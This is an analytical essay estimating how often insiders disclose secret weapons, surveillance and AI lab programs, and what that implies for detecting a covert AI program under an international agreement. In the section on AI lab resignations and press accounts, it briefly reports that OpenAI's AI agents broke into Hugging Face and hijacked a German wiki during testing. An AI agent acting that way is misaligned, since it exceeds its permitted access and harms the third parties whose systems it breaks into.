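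According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik showed that the program was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Britain shared his account with the United States, but neither government made it public. President Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December and did not raise it. On 14 May 1990, more than six months after the defection, the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow.

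Soviet officials had expected questions and chose to keep lying. In January 1990, Hoffman reports, the Foreign Ministry suggested giving the West some information about Sverdlovsk, but dropped the idea after the defence minister objected. The day after the protest, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Gorbachev a misleading account of the program. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. British and American experts first visited the laboratories in January 1991, about 15 months after Pasechnik arrived, and left more suspicious. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

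Pasechnik's disclosure therefore did not stop the program, which Gorbachev had secretly begun to scale back in 1987. It did turn a general suspicion into a specific accusation that other governments could press in private, and it led to the visits. The first visit came 15 months after the disclosure, and a delay that long could matter much more under an AI agreement.

Alibek, who was also an army colonel, left for the United States in the autumn of 1992 and supplied more detail. The rate below excludes him because Yeltsin had already ordered the offensive work to stop by then.

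Secrecy held much better in the part of the program that the Defence Ministry ran in its own institutes. Zilinskas calls it the larger and more important part, and wrote in 2016 that none of the officers and officials who ran it had spoken about it except to deny it. This fits a pattern of soldiers disclosing less than civilians, but Russian law also makes it a crime to reveal secret programs from before 1992, and military scientists had few chances to go abroad. The Federation of American Scientists mentions other defectors whose names are not public, and some may have come from the military side.

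### The nuclear programs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* names seven people who spied on it or its Canadian counterpart for the Soviet Union, and mentions an unidentified eighth. The seven include Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bombs. Spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two separately supplied the plutonium bomb's design, which reassured Soviet scientists that it wasn't an American trick.

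Vetting should have stopped some of these people. Fuchs had fled Germany because the Gestapo was hunting him as a Communist activist, and Hall, also a Communist, had been a labour organiser at college. But the wartime project could not be selective about talent, and several agencies shared responsibility for finding spies. Most of the spies acted out of conviction. At 19, Hall approached a Soviet representative in New York because he believed Moscow needed to know about the bomb to avoid being blackmailed after the war. Someone might tell a rival state about a covert AI program for similar reasons.

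Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had a strong moral objection but did not reveal the project while it was secret. He had joined so that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb, and he left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt. Security officers wrongly suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union and made him promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons. He adds to the person-years but not to the disclosures, as does any unknown objector who kept quiet.

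Israel built a reactor near Dimona with French help and has never officially confirmed that it makes weapons there. Mordechai Vanunu worked at the site as a technician for about nine years. Security officers questioned him about his left-wing politics and his Arab friends but let him stay, and he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs. After he was laid off in 1985, he took his story to *The Sunday Times*, which published it in October 1986. By then Israeli agents had abducted him in Rome, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Vanunu said that 2,700 people worked at Dimona and that about 150 of them could enter the underground plant where he worked.

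American intelligence had found Israel's Dimona reactor by 1960 and believed by the end of the 1960s that Israel had the bomb or could soon build one. Vanunu's photographs mainly changed what the public knew and experts' estimates of the arsenal's size. His case also shows that counts of insiders should include former staff, since he disclosed what he knew only after he had left.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s and then dismantled them, as President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993. According to later accounts, the weapons program had a staff of about 100 in the early 1980s and 300 by 1989. None of them is known to have disclosed the secret. Other governments still had strong suspicions, partly because a Soviet satellite had spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977. Dieter Gerhardt, a senior South African naval officer who spied for Moscow until his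 arrest in 1983, has said that he learned of nuclear dealings with Israel. If he knew of the bomb program through his work and passed on evidence of it, that would count as one disclosure.

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

The American program is the only one of the five with an official count of the people who knew about it. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some communications inside the United States without the warrants the law required. The NSA Inspector General counted 3,033 people with clearance for the program by January 2007. The NSA employed 1,936 of them, the FBI 467 and the CIA 460. The rest were mostly Justice Department lawyers, members of Congress, judges and White House officials.

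A program manager approved each person only if their work required it, a security officer ran a further check, and everyone signed a non-disclosure agreement. More than 190 people had been cleared after 30 days and more than 500 by June 2002. If that number then grew steadily, cleared people had known the secret for a total of about 5,300 person-years when *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. This estimate includes people who had moved to other work, because they still knew the secret, but leaves out staff at the telephone and internet companies that helped.

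Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer and one of the newspaper's sources, was not on the list. He said he called the *Times* from a pay phone in a subway station in 2004, according to ABA Journal's *Ex-DOJ Lawyer Says He Leaked News of Warrantless Wiretaps*. He had noticed that some officials seemed to be keeping a program from the court that was supposed to oversee it. Electrospaces' *Edward Snowden and the STELLARWIND report* (2020) explains that he could not describe the program's full scope because nobody had briefed him on it. A strict count of insiders would leave him out, as it would Ridenhour, who exposed My Lai without having been there.

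Another source was Russell Tice, a former NSA employee whose clearance the agency had revoked in May 2005, citing psychological concerns. The *Times* reported speaking to nearly a dozen current and former officials but did not say how many had clearance for the program. The rate below is based on the assumption that one did, and it would be ten times higher if ten did.

The public heard nothing for about 18 months after Tamm's call, partly because the White House had pressed the newspaper to hold the story. According to an NSA memorandum on the leak (NSA 2015), Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, told *Times* journalists more about the program in late 2005 in another attempt to stop publication. A government that learns of a leak early can try to persuade a domestic editor not to publish, but it has much less influence over a foreign inspector.

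### The rates and their uncertainty

One or two disclosures are too few to estimate the underlying probability, p, precisely. If a program had one disclosure in X person-years, the 95% range for p runs from about 0.025/X, where the chance of seeing any disclosure would have been only 2.5%, to 5.6/X, where the chance of seeing fewer than two would have been only 2.5%. With no disclosures, the upper limit is about 3/X, because a higher rate would have produced at least one disclosure more than 95% of the time. For the eight Manhattan Project spies, the range is 3.5/X to 15.8/X.

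The rates below are per 100,000 person-years. On this scale, Grimes's estimate of four in a million is 0.4, and his figure for the FBI laboratory is 25.

| Program | Person-years | Disclosures | Rate | 95% range | Rate if all staff knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 15,000 | 8 | 53 | 23–105 | 2 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 29,000 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.09–19 | 0.1 |
| Dimona | 3,000 | 1 | 33 | 0.8–190 | 2 |
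| South African bomb | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0–100 | not estimated |
| NSA surveillance | 5,300 | 1 | 19 | 0.5–110 | not estimated |

The 95% ranges allow only for chance. The choice of head count matters just as much, since counting all the staff instead of only the people who knew cuts the rate by a factor of 18 to 30 (last column). Grimes's 0.4 is lower than every non-zero rate based on the people who knew, which suggests that his high head counts lowered his estimate more than his choice of exposed cases raised it. But four of the five programs here also had known disclosures, so this sample is biased in the same direction as his.

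The Soviet rate is about a sixteenth of the Manhattan Project's, and their 95% ranges don't quite overlap. They would overlap if only 1,000 people in the Soviet program had known its purpose. Even if the gap is real, vetting is only one possible reason for it. Soviet scientists could rarely travel and faced severe punishment, while several of the Manhattan Project's spies were helping a country that was then an ally. The formula assumes that the eight spies were independent of one another, but they were not fully independent because the same foreign service was handling them.

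### Leaks from the whole cleared workforce

A much larger sample comes from referrals, the reports that American agencies send to the Justice Department when they think someone has illegally disclosed classified information. Like the NSA's memorandum on the *Times* story, these reports cover questions such as whether officials had already released the information. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, obtained the yearly totals. Agencies sent an average of 39 referrals a year from 2009 to 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018.

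Dividing annual referrals by the 2.8 million people who had access to classified material in October 2017 gives 1.4 referrals per 100,000 person-years for the earlier period and 4.2 for 2017. The 2017 rate is close to the Soviet program's 3.4, probably by coincidence, because referrals cover leaks of any secret and a cleared official may know hundreds.

Referrals miss leaks that agencies fail to notice or prefer not to report, and they sometimes concern people without clearances. Most leaks serve purposes other than exposing wrongdoing. Stephen Hess, a political scientist who had worked in two administrations, listed six reasons officials leak: to feel important, to win favour with a reporter, to promote or damage a policy, to hurt a rival, to test public reaction to a proposal, or to expose an abuse. In a survey of senior officials that Martin Linsky published in 1986, 42% said they had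 at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press, though not necessarily classified material.

Few of these motives would lead someone to reveal a covert AI program. An official who leaks to win a policy argument wants to change the policy without harming the government's standing, but evidence of a treaty breach would damage the whole government. The referral rate therefore probably overestimates p for a single hidden program.

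Known espionage is rarer still. Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for PERSEREC covers 209 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Not all of them had clearances. Dividing three by the same 2.8 million people gives about 0.1 per 100,000 person-years. The rate counts only publicly known spies, some of whom took many years to come to light.

### Disclosures that stay secret

The count of known Manhattan Project spies took decades to reach eight. By 1960 the public knew of only three: Alan Nunn May, whom Britain convicted in 1946, and Fuchs and David Greenglass, whom investigators caught in 1950. Hall's name came out in the mid-1990s, after the United States released decoded Soviet telegrams. George Koval became known in 2007 and Oscar Seborer in 2019. An analyst in 1960 would have put the disclosure rate at three eighths of the present estimate.

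The same happened with Pasechnik. The Spectator (1993) reported in January that the British press had never printed his name, and according to Zilinskas's earlier study, most people outside the security services first heard his story in 1994. The Soviet rate would rise to 14 per 100,000 person-years if three of the unnamed defectors had worked in the program and disclosed it before 1990. Because intelligence services hide their sources, public records tend to understate p for disclosures to foreign governments. The bias is much smaller for disclosures to newspapers, because newspapers aim to publish what they learn.

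One way to avoid the bias towards exposed secrets is to study programs that became known for other reasons, such as South Africa's nuclear bomb program, which de Klerk chose to announce. Another example is Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes during the Second World War. About 9,000 people worked there at its peak, and the public learned little about it until 1974, when the government allowed a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, to publish a book. If none of the 9,000 had spoken publicly in the 29 years after the war, the upper limit on the disclosure rate would be about 1 per 100,000 person-years, well below the central estimates for the Manhattan Project, Dimona and the NSA.

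Secrets leaked even from Bletchley Park. John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded German messages to Moscow. The public did not learn this for decades, so a count based on public information would have missed it during that time.

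## Disclosure rates in commercial AI labs

Judging how much selection lowers p requires a disclosure rate for people without security clearances. The staff of commercial AI labs are the natural comparison, since a covert program would want to recruit many of the same people. When they speak out, they resign with a general warning, give the press an anonymous account, report to a regulator, or release confidential evidence. A general warning is the least like exposing a covert program, because a verifier can't check a claim that labs are reckless.

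### Resignations and public warnings

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His post drew 104 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. A senior official in a covert program seems very unlikely to reply in the same way.

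David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left a few weeks later and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. His main example was already public knowledge. That summer, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

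At least six others left with a similar warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, and Steven Adler explained his departure from the company in January 2025. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising.

The best-known joint warning is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024. Its 13 signatories were eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic, according to Dataconomy's *Another day another AI warning that authorities wont care* (2024). Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous reporting process, and not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have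 failed. They released nothing confidential themselves.

### Press accounts, complaints and documents

OpenAI's exit agreements led to two disclosures in 2024. In May the news site Vox published company documents showing that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI. The company dropped the threat and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. In July *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. They said staff agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. The same grievance prompted several people to disclose within weeks, so the two disclosures were not independent.

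In August 2024 *Time* reported on an internal Google DeepMind letter, signed by nearly 200 staff, that urged the company to end its military contracts.

Anonymous accounts of safety or security failings are more common. The clearest ones all concern OpenAI:

- In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that the company had rushed the safety tests of a new model.
- That month *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had stolen details of OpenAI's technology in 2023.
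- In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time testers were given from months to days.
- In 2026 The Information reported on new model designs that would be harder to monitor.
- In the same year someone told *The New York Times* about warnings that executives had received before the Hugging Face break-in.

The hacking story is the closest of these to a single hidden fact. Executives told staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, and it stayed secret for about 15 months. If 500 people heard about it, that is about 625 person-years of secrecy. One disclosure in that time gives a rate of 160 per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% range from 4 to 900. The estimate has the same bias as Grimes's, because it starts from a secret that came out.

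Other secrets did not come out through staff. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and the public learned of it from independent researchers (*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan, 2026). Before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time, according to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The warnings became public only after the break-in.

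### Disputed cases

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he had shown three outside researchers a document on safety planning, with the sensitive parts removed.

In the second case, in autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they had broken its rules and "the trust essential to our work". Constantin writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research.

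In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information with outsiders or being the source for The Information. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator investigating the break-in, and they write that he tried to follow policies that were still being written. Balesni was working on joint commitments between companies and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang's account does not involve outsiders. She says she had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes. If all three accounts are right, none of these cases is a disclosure.

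A suspected spying case followed within weeks. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI said he had planted it a few days before it was found, according to Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). It is not publicly known whether any recording reached Saudi Arabia.

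The evidence is firmer for the Google engineer Linwei Ding. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced his indictment in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The counts below exclude him because he took the files in 2022 and 2023 and did not work for Google DeepMind.

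### Rates

No lab publishes a full series of head counts, so the figures below are rough yearly averages based on press reports and could be wrong by a third. They treat 2026 as a complete year.

| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,500 | 3,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| Anthropic | 700 | 1,800 | 4,000 | 6,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,500 | 17,500 |
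| Total | 7,200 | 10,800 | 16,000 | 34,000 |

The next table gives two counts for each kind of disclosure, with rates per 100,000 person-years as in the previous section. The narrow count includes only the clearest cases above and treats each article or complaint as one disclosure.

| Kind | Narrow count | Rate | Wide count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 8 resignations | 24 | 20, adding the other Right to Warn signatories | 59 |
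| Anonymous account to the press | 5 articles | 15 | 15, assuming three sources per article | 44 |
| Report to a regulator | 1 complaint | 3 | 13, adding 12 former OpenAI employees who filed a court brief against its restructuring in 2025 | 38 |
| Release of confidential evidence | 2 sets of documents | 6 | 8, adding the five fired researchers and Alfozan | 24 |

Leaving out general warnings, the narrow counts total 8 disclosures, or 24 per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% range of 10 to 46. The wide counts total 36, or 106 per 100,000. Both counts are incomplete, because technology reporters constantly quote unnamed lab employees, mostly about products, pay and office politics. If such sources supplied 100 articles a year, the press rate alone would be about 900 per 100,000. Only the stories about the hack and the exit agreements clearly revealed something a company had been hiding from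 the public, and counting only those gives a rate of 6.

The rates also depend on which staff are counted. Perhaps a third of lab staff know anything whose release would matter to a regulator. Counting only them would roughly triple every rate, raising the narrow total from 24 to 71.

The rate also varies by year and by company. The narrow count has five disclosures in 2024, one in 2025 and two in 2026, or 69, 9 and 13 per 100,000. Labs tightened their security after 2024, which may explain the fall, but 2024 was also the year of the dispute over exit agreements and followed a failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Altman. Eight disclosures are too few to separate these explanations. OpenAI accounts for seven of the eight with less than a third of the person-years. Reporters cover it more than its rivals, which explains some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a lab's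 management and recent history may matter as much as how it screens staff.

### How labs already screen and watch their staff

These rates describe a workforce that had already been through some vetting. Large American employers routinely check criminal records and past jobs. In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that companies including Google and OpenAI had stepped up their screening of staff out of concern about Chinese espionage. That year OpenAI also advertised for an investigator to work on insider risk, meaning threats from its own staff, and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, to its board.

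Labs then began to divide up knowledge much as governments do. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI staff could discuss some projects in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to those projects, and that the company had installed fingerprint scanners on sensitive rooms. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights would need the approval of two people.

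Leak investigations have also become more intrusive. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff gave leaked articles to a version of ChatGPT that had access to internal messages and suggested possible sources. The check of personal phones that autumn went further than the monitoring of classified networks described earlier, which covers government computers. Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissal frightened people they had worked with, because conduct that had been normal a month before could now end a career. If they are right, the 2026 rate may understate how many people at OpenAI would have spoken a year earlier.

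Labs lack a government investigator's power to look into a candidate's life, and they don't habitually refuse people over foreign ties. American adjudicators would have closely examined Alfozan, who is a foreign citizen and, according to Slashdot, a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in the Middle East. They might also have hesitated over some of the fired researchers. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London. Those roles would raise questions about foreign influence and outside activities. Vetting criteria would have been far less useful for screening out Coxon or Robinson, whose objections seem to have grown out of the work.

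### Legal protection in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for AI whistleblowers. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not have protected a pretraining researcher like Coxon.

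An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a superior. Neither statute covers messages to the press or to a safety group. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, wrote on social media that he knew of no law protecting the kind of sharing OpenAI alleged. Nolan concludes that the three researchers probably would not qualify as whistleblowers.

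Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of the reports employees make under SB 53. The summaries will provide the first official count of one kind of disclosure.

The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who go to the public if authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. It mostly helps staff employed in Europe, and it does not override national rules on classified information. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and a state would probably describe a covert program that way.

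The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would let employees of AI companies seek reinstatement and back pay after retaliation, but it appears not to have become law. Constantin reports that in October 2026, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

### The same people under state secrecy

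Lab staff would probably disclose less often if they worked in a covert program, however they were selected. A lab can fire a leaker, sue, or withhold shares, but a state can also send them to prison. Financial penalties do not deter everyone. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Reality Winner was sentenced to more than five years in prison for mailing one report. Lab employees can also meet reporters, travel, and keep private messages on their own phones. According to Korbak and colleagues, close contact with outside safety groups was part of the job until recently. A covert program would treat such contact as a warning sign.

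Like the Justice Department referrals, the lab rates include leaks of any secret rather than leaks of one particular secret. Most of the anonymous accounts were about how well a known company was testing known products.

Other differences suggest that a hidden project would see more disclosure. Nobody at these labs has yet had to decide whether to report a breach of an international agreement. Coxon and Robinson objected to risks that their employers were legally free to take, and on which reasonable colleagues disagreed. A hidden project that broke a treaty would be a definite wrong, with evidence an inspector could check. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would also offer asylum to anyone who reported it.

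Lab staff also have an easier option than disclosure. They can resign, publish a warning and find another job, usually without breaking the law. An insider in a covert program can't warn the public without revealing the program, so some people who would have published a warning if they worked at a lab would have to choose between disclosure and silence. If a quarter of the 20 people in the wide count of general warnings had chosen disclosure, the narrow rate would rise from 24 to 38 per 100,000. Others would leave quietly, as Rotblat did.

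Concern inside the labs also extends well beyond the people who resign. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees, about 7% of the company's average staff in 2026, signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Adding them to the general warnings would raise that rate to about 1,200. Signing alongside hundreds of colleagues takes far less courage than contacting a foreign inspector, and some signatories would accept a government's claim that a rival was cheating too. But the petition shows that many people in one workforce can share a worry about the pace of AI development, and everyone working on a secret program would learn of it at about the same time.

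## Estimating the reduction for a covert AI program

The calculations below start from the wide count of lab disclosures, about 100 per 100,000 person-years, because the narrow count leaves out most press sources. The narrow count, 24 per 100,000 person-years, serves as a check.

A covert program of 500 insiders that runs for three years accumulates 1,500 person-years. If its staff disclosed at the lab rate, the expected number of disclosures would be 1.5, and the chance of at least one would be 78%.

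### A factor for each cause

Selection, deterrence and compartmentation each multiply that rate by some fraction. Nobody has measured these fractions for a secret program, so the table gives a weak, a middle and a strong value for each. Multiplying the rate by the selection and deterrence fractions gives roughly the disclosure rate of the Manhattan Project in the weak column, the NSA's warrantless surveillance program in the middle column, and the Soviet biological weapons program in the strong column.

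| | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Deterrence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Compartmentation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All three multiplied | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.0075 |
| Disclosures per 100,000 person-years | 49 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Chance of at least one disclosure | 52% | 14% | 1.1% |

The weak value for selection assumes that a state rejects the worst-scoring tenth of candidates on a test only slightly better than chance. The middle value assumes a screen that rejects half of would-be disclosers and a tenth of everyone else. The strong value assumes that the state takes only the best-scoring 5% on the weak test, which leaves 45% of the original share of would-be disclosers. If such people are also half as likely to apply, about 23% remains. A state could hardly approach 10,000 researchers to fill 500 posts without attracting attention, so the strong value is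 close to the best that selection could do.

The deterrence values are the ratios of the three historical disclosure rates to the lab rate, adjusted for selection. The Manhattan Project had 53 disclosures per 100,000 person-years among people who knew its purpose, about half the lab rate. It relaxed its checks for scarce scientists, so selection explains little of the difference, which leaves a deterrence value of about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for the NSA program and 0.1 for the Soviet one. These values also include the effect of shared habits of secrecy, and they are very uncertain because the historical rates are.

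Other evidence on deterrence is mixed. In the survey of federal employees, fear of reprisal did not predict who had reported wrongdoing. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. A law against disclosure might discourage most people just as effectively, but one person can disclose a secret without the investors and colleagues that research needs.

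Compartmentation determines how many of the 500 know enough to expose the program. All of them know that it is secret, but some may not know that it breaks the agreement. Researchers who train a frontier model would almost certainly know what it is, and would know from the public agreement that such work is banned, so the weak value is 0.9. The strong value of 0.3 is close to a rough estimate of the share of lab staff who know anything that would matter to a regulator. The middle value is halfway between the two and is not based on separate evidence.

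At the middle values, the rate falls tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of disclosure falls from 78% to 14%. The strong values give a rate close to Grimes's four in a million, at which the chance would be 0.6%. If the starting rate comes from the narrow lab count instead, the chance would be 30% with no reduction and about 4% at the middle values. The choice of starting rate therefore matters about as much as any single factor.

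### What selection adds

At the middle values, selection reduces the disclosure rate by a factor of 1.8, compartmentation by 1.7, and deterrence by 3.3. How much selection changes the chance of a disclosure depends on what other measures the state takes.

| Share of the original rate left by selection | Chance with no other measures | Chance with middle deterrence and compartmentation |
|---|---|---|
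| 100% (no selection) | 78% | 24% |
| 90% | 74% | 22% |
| 56% | 57% | 14% |
| 25% | 31% | 7% |

At the middle value, a state that relied on screening alone would still be more likely than not to be exposed. For a state that already punishes leaks and divides up the work, choosing staff well lowers the chance of exposure by about ten percentage points but also excludes some talented people.

At the middle values, an analyst who attributed the whole difference between a secret program and a lab to vetting would conclude that vetting had cut disclosure tenfold, when it had cut it less than twofold.

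### How many people a project needs

Cutting the staff from 500 to 50 at the lab rate also lowers the chance of disclosure to 14%, even without vetting, threats or secrecy about the purpose. A state unsure how well it can judge candidates may therefore prefer to employ fewer people.

Published contributor lists give some idea of how many people it used to take to build a frontier model. They include people who worked on products, legal questions and public release, whom a covert program could do without, and they usually omit the people who built the data centres.

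| Size of program | Chance at the lab rate, three years | Chance after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 287 (contributors to GPT-4) | 58% | 8% |
| 500 | 78% | 14% |
| 1,254 (contributors to Gemini) | 98% | 31% |

These lists date from 2023. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 named more than 3,000 people. A leading American lab employs thousands of people in 2026, but most of them sell, support or study products, and no lab publishes the size of the group that trains its newest model. About 200 researchers worked on DeepSeek's main papers, which suggests that a capable state could run a covert program with a few hundred.

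AI systems are reducing this number. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Software is easy to copy and harder to find than people. It is also a poor source for the verifier, because the state controls its training and can run it without an outside connection.

A state with fewer posts to fill can also be more selective. Suppose 1,000 qualified researchers would accept a place. To fill 500 posts, investigators using the weak test must take half of them, and the share of would-be disclosers among those hired is 72% of the share among all 1,000. To fill 50 posts, they can take the top-scoring 5%, which lowers that figure to 45%. With no other measures, cutting the number of posts from 500 to 50 reduces the chance of a disclosure over three years from 66% to about 7%. Most of that reduction comes from the smaller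 head count, but automation would also make vetting more effective.

Automation does not remove the need for chips. Industry researchers told Scher's sources that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. A state that wants to reach the frontier has to test its ideas on large clusters, which need people to build, supply and run them.

### People outside the vetted core

Builders, electricians, hauliers, chip dealers and data-centre technicians rarely know what a cluster is for, so their disclosure rate should be much lower than a researcher's. If there are 2,000 of them and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disclosing per year, the chance of at least one disclosure over three years is 45%. For the 500 vetted insiders, the chance is 14% after a tenfold cut in their disclosure rate. For the two groups together, it is 53%.

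Even if every researcher were perfectly loyal, this program would still have close to a 50% chance of disclosure. The estimate depends heavily on the disclosure rate for builders, which nobody has measured. If that rate were 1 in 100,000, the outer group's chance of disclosure would be only 6%, and the combined chance 19%.

A state can vet its own guards and technicians and use military engineers for construction, but it has much less control over foreign suppliers. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace restricted Nvidia chips into China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns an importer that had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. None of this required an insider. A dealer who tells an investigator about a suspicious customer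 may never learn that a covert program exists. The call would therefore not count as a disclosure, but it could still expose the program.

New AI chips are hard to hide because a few companies control key steps in making them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. They argue that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. If so, a state that wanted a covert program would have to set chips aside before the agreement began. The people who moved them would have broken no agreement at the time, and might realize they had helped a covert program only when their government signed one.

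Small sites need fewer workers, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that such sites also leave fewer traces of every kind. A state can keep each site below the roughly 10 megawatts that satellites reliably detect, but it then needs more sites, each with its own builders, guards and power supply.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the size of a covert AI program comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. The group calls the agreement Plan A, and a supplement covers covert projects.

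The supplement measures a covert project by its chips. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and the United States' side of the agreement are carried out competently. On those assumptions, it estimates with 80% confidence that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the agreement. The median estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. The scenario uses a hidden stock of about 500,000, compared with 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

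In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, says that inspectors could track down about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project with the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that a government could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

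These figures are more optimistic than the results researchers have achieved from public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that hold only 15%, though it was looking only for large sites. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the 4.5 million untraced chips to China. Governments could demand sales records and send inspectors, which Epoch could not, so 98.5% isn't implausible. But the last 20 percentage points depend on co-operation from companies and tips from people who know where chips went.

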